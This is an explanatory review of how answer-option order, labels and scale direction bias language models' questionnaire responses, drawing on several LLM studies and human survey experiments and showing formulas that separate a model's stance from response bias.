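# Option-order, label and scale-direction effects in language model questionnaire answers

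## What besides the question can change a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers now give these models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, including personality inventories, value surveys and political opinion polls. They score the answers and use the scores to describe a model as agreeable, risk-averse or left-leaning, and to compare successive releases.

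A model may answer the same question differently when the options appear in another order, when they are labeled with different letters or numbers, or when a rating scale starts at "disagree" instead of "agree".

### From questionnaire to score

An *item* is a single question or statement. The prompt usually presents it with a list of labelled answer options and an instruction on how to reply. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) used a typical template for 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The prompt gave the question, listed the numbered options ("1=Very important", "2=Rather important" and so on), and told the model to reply with only the number of the option it chose. A short program then recorded the option that matched the number.

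Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore ran each prompt 25 times on each model and analyzed the share of replies each option received. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) labeled the options of American opinion-poll questions with letters and collected 50 replies to each question. Labels are not strictly necessary, since a prompt can instead require the exact wording of an option, such as "Somewhat like me", as in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). The options must still appear in some order, and that study used each list in both forward and reverse order.

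The researcher scores a trait by converting each recorded option into points, for instance from 5 for "Strongly agree" down to 1 for "Strongly disagree", and averaging the points over all the items that measure that trait. The points don't depend on the option's label in the prompt, so "Strongly agree" counts for 5 points whether it is labelled A or 1.

### One statement in four forms

A *form* is a version of a question with a particular option order, set of labels and scale direction. The table shows four forms of the statement "I worry about things". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives this statement as an example of an item that measures neuroticism.

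| Line | Original | Scale reversed | Letters reassigned | Numbers for letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Strongly agree | A. Strongly disagree | E. Strongly agree | 1. Strongly agree |
| 2 | B. Agree | B. Disagree | D. Agree | 2. Agree |
| 3 | C. Neither | C. Neither | C. Neither | 3. Neither |
| 4 | D. Disagree | D. Agree | B. Disagree | 4. Disagree |
| 5 | E. Strongly disagree | E. Strongly agree | A. Strongly disagree | 5. Strongly disagree |

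Every form offers the same five answers to the same statement, so a respondent who considered only the content would give the same answer each time. A *position effect* occurs when an option's place in the list changes how often respondents choose it. *Primacy* is a position effect that favours the first option printed, and *recency* is one that favours the last. A *label effect* occurs when the letter, number or word attached to an option changes how often respondents choose it. *Scale direction* is whether a rating scale is printed from agree to disagree or from disagree to agree.

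When the options have letters, reversing the scale changes position and letter together. "Strongly agree", for example, moves from the first line, with the letter A, to the last line, with the letter E. Suppose a model chooses it in 60 of 100 replies to the original form and 40 of 100 replies to the reversed form. The drop may come from a tendency to choose the first line, a tendency to choose the letter A, or both, and there is no way to tell which from these two numbers alone.

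A form that keeps the original option order but gives each option its letter from the reversed form can separate the effect of letter from the effect of position. For example, "Strongly agree" might get 60 replies in the original form and 40 in the reversed form. If it still gets 60 when only the letters change, position accounts for the whole drop, and if it gets 40, the letter does. A complete design adds one more form, with the order reversed and each option keeping its original letter, because a letter's effect may depend on its position. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, crossed order and label in this way and found that both affected the models they tested.

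Published experiments reverse option order in different ways. In the example that Tjuatja and colleagues print, the letters run A, B, C down the page in both forms, so each option that moves also changes its letter. In the example that Rupprecht and colleagues print, each option keeps its number, so "4=Not important at all" comes above "1=Very important" and only position changes. However, they describe the same manipulation in the text as renumbering the options from the top, which would change both position and label. A result reported as an effect of option order may therefore be a position effect alone or a combined position and label effect.

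### Keying, acquiescence and stance

A model can also choose "agree" whatever the statement says, a tendency called *acquiescence*. Questionnaire writers try to detect it by mixing two kinds of item. "I worry about things" is *forward-keyed*, meaning that agreement raises the neuroticism score. "I keep my cool" is *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement lowers it, so the researcher reverses the item's score before averaging (a 5 counts as a 1). An anxious respondent agrees with the first item and disagrees with the second, while an acquiescent one agrees with both.

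*Response bias* is the general term for any pull on answers that does not depend on the content of the question. It covers position effects, label effects and acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues write the recorded answer to an item as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer in points, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is a constant pull towards one end of the scale, and ε is random noise. Ignoring noise, a model with no leaning on the trait (θ = 3) and a bias of one point towards agreement (b = 1) answers 4 to every item. A questionnaire made up only of forward-keyed items gives it a neuroticism score of 4, which makes it look anxious. One made up only of reverse-keyed items gives the same model a 2, which makes it look calm,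 because the researcher scores each 4 as a 2.

If every item appears on the original form above, "Strongly agree" is always on the first line and always labelled A, so b in the equation combines any pull from the wording, the position and the letter. Reverse-keyed items show that answers lean towards one end of the scale, but not why. In language models, the lean is not always towards agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pull towards the word "no", whether "no" meant disagreeing or agreeing.

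What remains once response bias is out of the way is the *stance*: the part of a model's answer that stays the same across logically equivalent forms. It is a regularity in the answers and implies nothing about belief. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, estimates it from pairs of forms that pose the same decision and differ in one feature, such as which option comes first. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a certain course of action when that course has the favoured feature, here the first line, and p₋ the probability when the alternative has it. Then

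stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

A model that always endorses the course has p₊ = p₋ = 1, which gives a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that always picks the first line has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, which gives a stance of 0 and a bias of 1. With p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.4, the stance is a weak 0.2 in favour and the bias is 0.4. A researcher who saw only the form that produced the 0.8 would have reported strong support.

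Huang points out that verdict, label and position are especially hard to separate in yes/no questions because all three are tied to one word. A model that replies "yes" to "Do you approve?" may be endorsing the action, favouring the word "yes", or favouring whichever option the prompt lists first.

### The same effects in people

Survey researchers encountered these problems long before language models existed. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviews experiments on option order that go back to 1927.

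Researchers can detect acquiescence by asking about a statement and its exact opposite. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) summarises an experiment of this kind that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981. One statement was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States; the other reversed the two. The first statement drew agreement from 59.6 per cent of respondents, but only 43.2 per cent disagreed with the second. People who blamed both equally could reject both statements, but that would have raised disagreement with the second relative to agreement with the first. Krosnick puts the average effect of acquiescence across many such studies at about 10 per cent.

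Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed the classic experiment on option order in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a large American household survey, showed respondents a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Two thirds of the respondents saw the standard order and one third saw it reversed. Honesty was among the top three for 65.7 per cent of respondents when it was third from the top of the card, and for 48.4 per cent when it was third from the bottom. Good manners fell from 26.4 to 10.1 per cent, and from fifth place in the ranking to eleventh, when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. The underlying contrast between people who value self-direction and people who value conformity was the same under both orders, but the changes in how often qualities were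 chosen are a problem for anyone who wants to compare those percentages.

Krosnick and Alwin explained the primacy effect by *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one. Someone reading a card starts at the top, finds reasons in favour of the early options, and has less attention left for the later ones. Reading the options aloud should have the opposite effect, because each new option interrupts thought about the previous one, and only the last is followed by a pause. The evidence largely fits this explanation. In Krosnick's review, every order effect in visually presented lists was a primacy effect, and nearly all those in spoken lists were recency effects. The typical spoken effect is small, though. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled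 548 telephone experiments with two-option questions and found an average shift of 2.19 percentage points towards the option read last.

Rating scales behave somewhat differently, because the few spoken experiments that Krosnick cites found primacy there too. Michael Nicholls and colleagues (2006) ran the experiment closest to the reversed form above, with 292 students in Australia. The students rated positive statements about university, such as "My course has been enjoyable", on a five-point scale. The scale ran from "definitely agree" on the left to "definitely disagree" on the right for one group, and the opposite way for the other. Scores were significantly higher on the agree-first scale, according to Boise State University's *Ascending vs. descending order of response options*. Jarrett (2006) reports in *Satisfaction guaranteed!* that the agree-first group chose "definitely agree"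 for 27 per cent more statements than the disagree-first group, which chose "mostly disagree" more often. A general wish to agree cannot explain the gap by itself, since both groups read the same statements. Nicholls and colleagues attributed it to a human tendency to pay more attention to the left side of space.

Much larger shifts are possible. In *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, Keusch and Yan (2018) had 502 members of an Austrian online panel rate brands on six-point scales. On the item "trustworthy", 68 per cent placed one brand in the low half of the scale when the scale started at the low end, compared with 32.5 per cent when it started at the high end. The shift was larger among respondents who rushed, but it also appeared among the others, so satisficing is probably not the whole cause. Keusch and Yan also list several earlier experiments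 that found no such effect.

Labels also affect people's answers. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, describe a German survey that asked adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered 0 to 10, 34 per cent chose a value at or below the midpoint. When the same points were numbered −5 to +5, 13 per cent did. Respondents took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was numbered 0, but outright failure when it was numbered −5. Changing a label can therefore change what an option means, and the two forms are then not quite equivalent. James Hartley and Lucy Betts (2010) varied the direction of the words and the direction of the numbers separately. According to Boise State University, ratings were highest, of the four layouts, when the favourable word and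 the number 10 both came first.

These findings about people don't necessarily apply to language models. The options in a text prompt are not laid out from left to right in space, and a program does not get tired partway through a list. Tjuatja and colleagues found that nine models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern. Rupprecht and colleagues found a recency effect in written prompts, where people show a primacy effect.

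### What a single score contains

A score from one form reflects both stance and response bias, and two model versions may differ in either. Suppose both versions have a neuroticism level of 3, but the older has a bias of 0.6 towards agreement and the newer a bias of 0.1. On a questionnaire of forward-keyed items, the older version scores 3.6 and the newer 3.1, and a researcher could report that the model has become calmer. This would be a *false trend*, a difference in score between model versions that comes from response bias and not from stance. It is just as possible for a fall in bias to cancel a real rise in the trait and leave the score unchanged. Such errors are plausible because Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in personality answers among 56 models to response bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people. However, those models came from many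 developers, and successive versions of one model may differ less in their bias, or more.

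## Do models favour certain positions and certain labels?

Almost every language model researchers have tested favours some positions or labels over others, but it is much less clear which ones. The first experiments suggested that models favour particular letters, above all A. Later work with the World Values Survey suggested that they favour the last option in the list. The largest experiment, from 2026, found both position and label preferences in recent models, often in opposite directions from one model to the next.

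### The first experiments

In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the options of 271 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They tested nine models: Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, the chat version of each, another Llama 2 variant called Solar, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each question they counted how often a model chose the same option when it was listed first and when it was listed last, then averaged the difference across all questions. If order had no effect, this average would be close to zero.

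As a control, they also put typing errors into the same questions, which does not change how people answer. Every model's answers shifted significantly under some of these errors, so a shift after a reversal may show only that a model is sensitive to any edit of the prompt. Models further trained on human ratings of their replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) tended to be less sensitive to changes in the form of the question, but more sensitive to typing errors. Larger models were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

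The results do not settle whether these models showed primacy (favouring the first option) or recency (favouring the last). The published formula subtracts the count for the first position from the count for the last, so a positive value should mean recency. Yet Tjuatja and colleagues treat positive values as the human pattern, which for written questions is primacy. The experiment also changed position and letter together, so it could not separate their effects.

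In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured how strongly models favour a particular letter. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models. The questions covered matters such as sex, health insurance and income. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which are a rough measure of its size. Because a model picks its next word from a probability distribution, they could read off the probability of each option's letter instead of collecting replies. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

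They repeated each question with the answers in every possible order, or in a sample of orders for the longest lists and for OpenAI's models. The letters always ran A, B, C down the page. Averaging over the orders gives the probability that a model picks the letter A regardless of which answer stands next to it. For a question with k options, the *A-bias* is

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

With two options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.5, one that never picks A has −0.5, and one that ignores the letters has 0. With five options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.8.

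All the models showed substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the option labelled A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose the same letter for nearly every question. Further training to follow instructions did not weaken it much. On the question about a person's sex, the small model GPT-2 appears to represent a population with far too many women when the answers are in one order, and far too many men when the order is reversed. Once the researchers averaged over all orders, most of the differences between the models without instruction training disappeared, and their answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

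Because A always labelled the first answer, A-bias in this experiment could reflect a preference for the letter, the position or both. To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they randomised letter and position separately. They tested five families of openly available models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA). The question about sex then has four forms, because either answer can come first and either can be labelled A. The researchers collected 3,000 randomised responses for each model and question, and tested whether the model chose each letter equally often and each position equally often.

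On most questions the choices did neither. Label effects were more widespread than position effects, and the tendency to choose A was generally stronger than the tendency to choose the first option listed, especially in the smaller models. Both effects tended to weaken in larger models, the position effect more than the label effect. With 3,000 responses the test could detect even small departures from an even spread, so the number of questions with significant effects shows how common the effects were but little about their size.

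Knowledge tests can also show these effects, because each question has a correct answer that researchers can move. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this with 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 53.1 per cent. Its score rose to 68.2 per cent when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2 when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the correct answer was always C (74.2 per cent) and lowest when it was always D (60.9). An instruction-tuned Falcon model showed almost the reverse of LLaMA's pattern, scoring 38.3 per cent when the correct answer was always A and 69.1 when it was always D.

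Zheng and colleagues made two changes to find out whether models were favouring an option's letter or its position. First they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, which let them tell a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Then they removed the letters and had the model give the text of the option, which leaves only the effect of position.

The imbalance is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across letters, where accuracy for a letter is the percentage of questions the model got right when that letter marked the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. On ARC, a test of school science, the values were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Most of the imbalance in this model therefore came from the letters.

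Removing the letters reduced the imbalance in most of the other models, but it remained pronounced in three, including the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. In two Llama 2 models it rose slightly on two of the tests, which suggests that preferences for certain letters and for certain positions had partly cancelled each other out. The comparison is also harder to interpret for the openly available models than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole answers, adjusted for length, so they changed the way they read the answer as well as the labels.

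Both 2023 experiments that separated the effect of position from the effect of label found that the label letters had the stronger effect. However, they used models that are now several generations old, many of which had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Recency in nine models

Rupprecht and colleagues returned to attitude questions in 2025. They gave nine models 62 World Values Survey questions in twelve versions and repeated each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The versions included typing errors, paraphrases, added or missing middle options, and a reversed order. Only the original and the plain reversal bear on position, and they account for 27,900 of the interviews.

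The researchers expected models to favour the first option listed (primacy), as people tend to when they read a printed questionnaire. They took the option that came first in the original order, such as "Very important", and compared how often each model chose it there with how often it chose it when the list was reversed and the option came last. All nine models chose it more often when it came last.

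The table lists the increases in the same order as their chart. The last column gives the share of the 62 questions on which reversing the options did not change the distribution of a model's answers at all.

| Model | Increase when the option moves from first to last | Questions with identical answers in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 118% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,027% | 8% |
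| Mistral 7B | 15% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82% | 32% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 189% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 0% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 100% | 53% |

The 2,027 per cent increase for Llama 3.1 8B means that the model chose the option about 21 times as often. Each version of the questionnaire produced at most 62 × 25 = 1,550 replies per model, so the model can have chosen the first-printed option in no more than about 73 of them, or under 5 per cent. The ratio is so large partly because this starting number is very small, but the model still almost never picked the first option.

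The first column measures only a shift in one direction, whereas a low share of identical answers can also reflect random variation. Llama 3.2 1B has the smallest recency effect in the table, yet its answers changed on every question. The smaller models gave more varied replies to the same prompt, and two sets of 25 varied replies rarely match exactly, even when the prompt is unchanged. Mistral 7B, with a small increase and a high share of identical answers, is the clearest example of a model on which order had little effect. Larger models are not reliably less affected, since Llama 3.3 70B, by far the largest of the Llama models, chose the option more than twice as often when it came last.

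This comparison shows that models choose the last position more often than the first. Because it leaves out the positions in between, it can't show whether models favour the last position or avoid the first. Rupprecht and colleagues also describe the numbering of the reversed list in two ways, so part of the effect could be a preference for certain numbers.

### Splitting a yes/no answer into word and position

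Huang designed an experiment that separates the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its label in questions with only two answers. It uses 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and the redistribution of money. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differ in how much *reasoning*, or working text, a model may write before its answer. The experiment ran from June to August 2026 and included 1,353,104 trials, each in a fresh conversation.

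Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18. Huang calculates the margins of error by resampling those 18 dilemmas, so their number matters more than the 1.35 million trials, which only make each probability more precise.

Huang uses two questions that differ in one word: "Do you approve" of a certain action, and "Do you oppose" it. He asks each question twice, once with the instruction to answer "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". The table shows which answer endorses the action in each of the four forms, and whether that answer is listed first or second.

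| Question | Instruction: "yes or no" | Instruction: "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | "yes", printed first | "yes", printed last |
| Do you oppose? | "no", printed last | "no", printed first |

When the options are printed as "yes or no", d₁ is the probability that the model endorses the action when asked "Do you approve?" minus the probability that it endorses it when asked "Do you oppose?". The same difference for "no or yes" is d₂. A model that answers only from the content endorses the action equally often under both questions, so d₁ and d₂ are both 0. A model that always says "no" never endorses the action under "approve" and always endorses it under "oppose", so both are −1.

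A preference for a word pushes d₁ and d₂ in the same direction. A preference for a place pushes them in opposite directions, since "yes" moves from first to last when the order changes. This gives

d₁ = word + position

d₂ = word − position

and therefore

word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

A positive word part means a pull towards "yes", and a negative one means a pull towards "no". A positive position part means a pull towards the first-printed answer, and a negative one means a pull towards the last-printed one. The two parts always add up to exactly d₁ because both come from the same two measurements.

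Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning has the largest d₁ in the experiment, −0.908. In other words, it answered "no" almost every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Its results imply a d₂ of −0.484, so the tendency was much weaker when "no" came first. The split is then

word = (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696

position = (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

or, after rounding, −0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21. About three quarters of the bias is a pull towards the word "no", and the rest is a pull towards whichever answer comes last. In the "yes or no" order the two work together, because "no" is also the last word. In the "no or yes" order they work against each other.

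These figures rest on partial data, because each calculation needs a readable reply to all four forms and only 736 of this model's 1,728 sets were complete. More than 95 per cent of replies were readable when "yes" came first, but only 56 per cent (for "oppose") and 74 per cent (for "approve") were readable when "no" came first. Since d₂ is calculated entirely from the forms with the most missing replies, the exact split between word and position is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning shows a similar pattern with 91 per cent of its sets complete. Its total is −0.74, of which −0.40 is word and −0.33 is position. Missing replies are therefore unlikely to have created the pattern.

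Neutrality is a poor explanation for most of the effect. A respondent who neither approves nor opposes could consistently say "no" to both questions, and Huang concedes that yes/no answers alone cannot rule this out. But a neutral model should also reject both descriptions when letters replace the words, by picking whichever letter stands for "no". With the letters A and B, Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference for the negative verdict, although here too the data were thin, with 66 of 144 sets complete and only 11 dilemmas represented. When models could answer in their own words, 97.5 per cent of replies in the 21 configurations tested took one side.

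In the rest of the experiment, the position part of the yes/no split was usually smaller. It favoured the last-printed answer in 11 of the 23 configurations, all of them Claude or GPT models, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Both Gemini models leaned slightly towards the first-printed answer, by 0.03 and 0.05. The word part favoured "yes" by 0.18 in GPT-5.4 mini with low reasoning, so it did not always favour "no".

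Huang reports 276 estimates, including those for the letters, numbers and signs described below, so some will look like effects by chance. If there were no effects, about 14 estimates should have had margins of error that exclude zero, but 139 did. After a correction for the number of estimates, and with very small effects set aside, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one effect. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning.

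### The same dilemmas with letters, numbers and signs

In a yes/no question, the label is also the meaning of the answer, so Huang repeated the questions with arbitrary labels, using instructions such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Each question has eight forms because three features vary independently: whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and whether the instruction mentions yes or no first. Averaging over two features at a time isolates a model's preference for a letter, for a position, and for answering yes, which some models favour whatever its label. The same eight forms exist with 1 and 2 and with + and −.

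The label effect had a margin of error that excluded zero in 12 of the 23 configurations. All 12 favoured B, whereas the bias found in 2023 was towards A. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had a label effect of −0.32, meaning it chose B in about 66 of every 100 replies and A in 34, although each letter stood for each answer equally often. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an effect of −0.40, or about 70 replies of B to 30 of A.

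A model's preference within one pair of labels is a poor guide to its preference within another. Opus 5 had a pull of 0.31 towards the minus sign, but no measurable preference between 1 and 2. Across 13 pairs of labels, Huang found that the pulls tended to grow as the labels came closer to real words for yes and no. Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "I do not" over "I do" by 0.60 on the nine dilemmas with usable replies. Plus and minus signs fall somewhere between numbers and words, since a minus sign already suggests a negative answer.

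The effect of position also depends on the labels, and in some models changing the labels reverses it. The table shows six models, the first five without reasoning and Gemini with high reasoning. Positive numbers mean the model favours the first-printed answer, and negative numbers mean it favours the last. An asterisk marks numbers whose margin of error excludes zero.

| Model | yes/no | A/B | 1/2 | +/− |
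|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33* | −0.15* | −0.07 | −0.20* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.21* | −0.08* | −0.13* | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.13* | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.13* |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.09* | +0.09* | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.05* | −0.07* | −0.08* | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.05* | −0.06* | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna favour the last answer with every set of labels. Sonnet 4.6 favours the last answer when the answers are "yes" and "no", and the first by almost the same amount when they are plus and minus signs. This reversal is probably real, because it appeared again in two other configurations of the same model with different reasoning settings. Opus 5 switches direction between yes/no and A/B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also appears to switch, but its preferences are so small that they could be due to chance, given the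 many estimates.

Sonnet 4.6's position effect depended on the answer labels. The model showed recency on yes/no questions, primacy with plus and minus signs, and a negligible position effect with letters or numbers. A study that used only one of these formats would have been correct about its own questionnaire, but its result might not have applied to the others.

### Why studies disagree about primacy and recency

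The number of options partly determines which position preferences can appear. With two options, any shift away from the first is a shift towards the last, but longer lists allow other patterns. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 1,000 questions in which each letter was correct 250 times. It chose A 22.5 per cent of the time, B 25.6, C 32.3 and D 19.6. Comparing only the first and last options would show a slight primacy effect and miss the much larger preference for the third. Long scales also seem less stable in general. When Rupprecht and colleagues changed the prompt, nearly all the models reproduced their original answers less often on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one.

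A study's choice of labels can also determine which effect it finds. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour A because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, which is even more common, the small models switched their preference from A to I. They then labelled the options R, S, N, L and so on, letters that are about equally common in written English. Label effects became somewhat less frequent, but position effects became considerably stronger, in large models as well as small ones. A strong label effect can apparently hide a position effect. This may be why studies that letter their options A, B, C tend to attribute the bias to the letters, while Rupprecht and colleagues, who numbered their options, found a strong effect of order.

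The wording of the rest of the prompt matters too. The clearest measurement comes from a related task, in which a model chooses between two conflicting documents instead of two answer options. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave pairs of short texts to a version of Google's Gemma 4 model. The texts in each pair recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and Fitch asked the model which to use. Fitch swapped the order of the texts and the roles of the words, so that a preference for one word would not be mistaken for an effect of order.

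The model favoured the text it read first in all ten versions of the prompt, but the strength of this primacy effect varied widely. The odds of choosing a word when its text came first were about 1.4 times the odds when it came second in the version with the weakest effect, and about 5.9 times in the version with the strongest. The effect was strongest when the two texts were identical apart from the recommended word and had neutral headings. It was weakest when their sentences differed and the headings presented one as an official guideline and the other as a recent update. The experiment covers one model and 13 pairs of words, and its results may not carry over to answer options, but it shows that a position effect measured with one prompt can be much weaker or stronger with another.

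Experiments with answer options support the same conclusion. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model tended to avoid C when the prompt contained no solved examples, but favoured it when the prompt began with five. Huang reran the dilemmas on three models, replacing the switch between "approve" and "oppose" with two fully reworded questions, one about each course of action. Sonnet 4.5's bias towards the last answer fell by about half, while its bias towards "no" rose from 0.70 to 0.85.

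Even "position" means different things across the studies. In Rupprecht and colleagues' work, it is a place in a list of up to about ten answers. In Huang's yes/no and letter results, it is the order of two short phrases within an instruction. The researchers also measured answers differently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the probability of the next letter, while Rupprecht and colleagues and Huang used the models' written replies. Earlier work that Rupprecht and colleagues cite found that a model's most probable first word can misrepresent its full reply.

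Models differ even when a single study tests them all in the same way. Zheng and colleagues expected models from the same family to share their preferences, because the developer had trained them on the same data, but they found no such pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes. A single model's preference did carry over moderately from one subject to another. For example, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA favoured A and B on all the tests when the prompt included no solved examples. A researcher can therefore learn something about a model's bias on new questions by measuring its bias on old ones, provided the labels and the prompt stay the same, but cannot safely assume that another model in the family has the same bias.

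## What happens when the agreement scale is reversed?

Researchers can reverse an agreement question in two ways. They can reverse only the printed scale, listing the answers from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" instead of the other way round, or they can keep the scale and replace a forward-keyed statement such as "I worry about things" with a reverse-keyed one such as "I keep my cool".

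Reversing the printed scale and changing the statement expose different biases. A model that favours the first line or the number 1 gives different answers when the scale changes direction. A model that agrees with everything chooses "Strongly agree" wherever it appears, so its bias shows only when the statement changes.

### Crossing the two changes

Suppose a model's true agreement with a statement is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means "Strongly agree". Its answers also shift 0.3 points towards agreement because of acquiescence, and 0.4 points towards whichever end of the scale comes first. Its true agreement with the reversed statement is 2, which is as far below the midpoint of 3 as 4 is above it. The table gives the model's average answers before any reverse-scoring.

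| Statement | "Agree" end first | "Disagree" end first |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | 4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 4.7 | 4 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 3.9 |
| Reverse-keyed | 2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.7 | 2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.9 |

A researcher who sees only the four averages can work back to all three quantities:

acquiescence = (4.7 + 3.9 + 2.7 + 1.9) / 4 − 3 = 0.3

pull to the first end = (4.7 − 3.9 + 2.7 − 1.9) / 4 = 0.4

true agreement = 3 + (4.7 + 3.9 − 2.7 − 1.9) / 4 = 4

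If the researcher has only the forward-keyed half of the table, the scores for the two scale directions are 4.7 and 3.9. Half the difference gives the correct pull of 0.4, but the average of 4.3 still includes acquiescence, so the reverse-keyed half is also needed.

If the questionnaire includes both statements but always lists the "agree" end first, the model's answers are 4.7 and 2.7. Adding half their difference to the midpoint of 3 gives the model's true agreement, 4. The average of the two answers is 0.7 above the midpoint. More than half of that 0.7 comes from a pull towards the first line, although all of it together looks like strong acquiescence. With the "disagree" end first, the model answers the same statements with 3.9 and 1.9. Their average is 0.1 below the midpoint, so the same model seems slightly inclined to disagree.

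These sums are correct only if each bias adds the same amount to every answer. Near the ends of the scale it can't always do so, because no answer can go above 5 or below 1. If the model's true agreement were 4.8, the top left cell would be 5.5, but the model could answer at most 5. The other cells would be 4.7, 1.9 and 1.1. With 5 in the top left cell, the formulas would give an acquiescence of 0.18, a pull of 0.28 and a true agreement of 4.68, all too low.

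A small measured bias may mean only that the answers were already close to the end of the scale. In the table, changing the printed direction now moves the forward-keyed answer by 0.3 and the reverse-keyed one by 0.8, whereas both moved by 0.8 before. Huang found a similar pattern in yes/no answers, where equivalent forms agreed on dilemmas where a model strongly favored one answer and diverged most when it was nearly evenly split.

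Whole-number answers cause a related error. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt cannot answer 4.7. If it rounds, the four cells become 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the formulas give 0.5 for both biases. Averaging over many replies or many items reduces this error.

### Reversing the printed scale

Several experiments have changed only the printed direction of the scale, and this can shift answers substantially. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave World Values Survey questions to Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They asked it to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as women, Germans or conservatives. They also tested versions trained further on Reddit posts from each group. Each version answered every question 500 times, about half of them with the scale reversed. The researchers then converted all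 answers to the original direction on a range from 0 to 1.

When the model received a description of the group, its average answer was between 0.44 and about 0.50 with the original scale and between 0.25 and 0.27 with the reversed one. Across both methods, the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 and averaged about 0.20, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The average was higher with the original scale in all 20 comparisons. Williams and colleagues interpret this as a preference for options late in the list, and they attribute it to the underlying model because it appeared with both methods. It is unclear from their description whether each option kept its number, so the model may prefer a position, a number or both.

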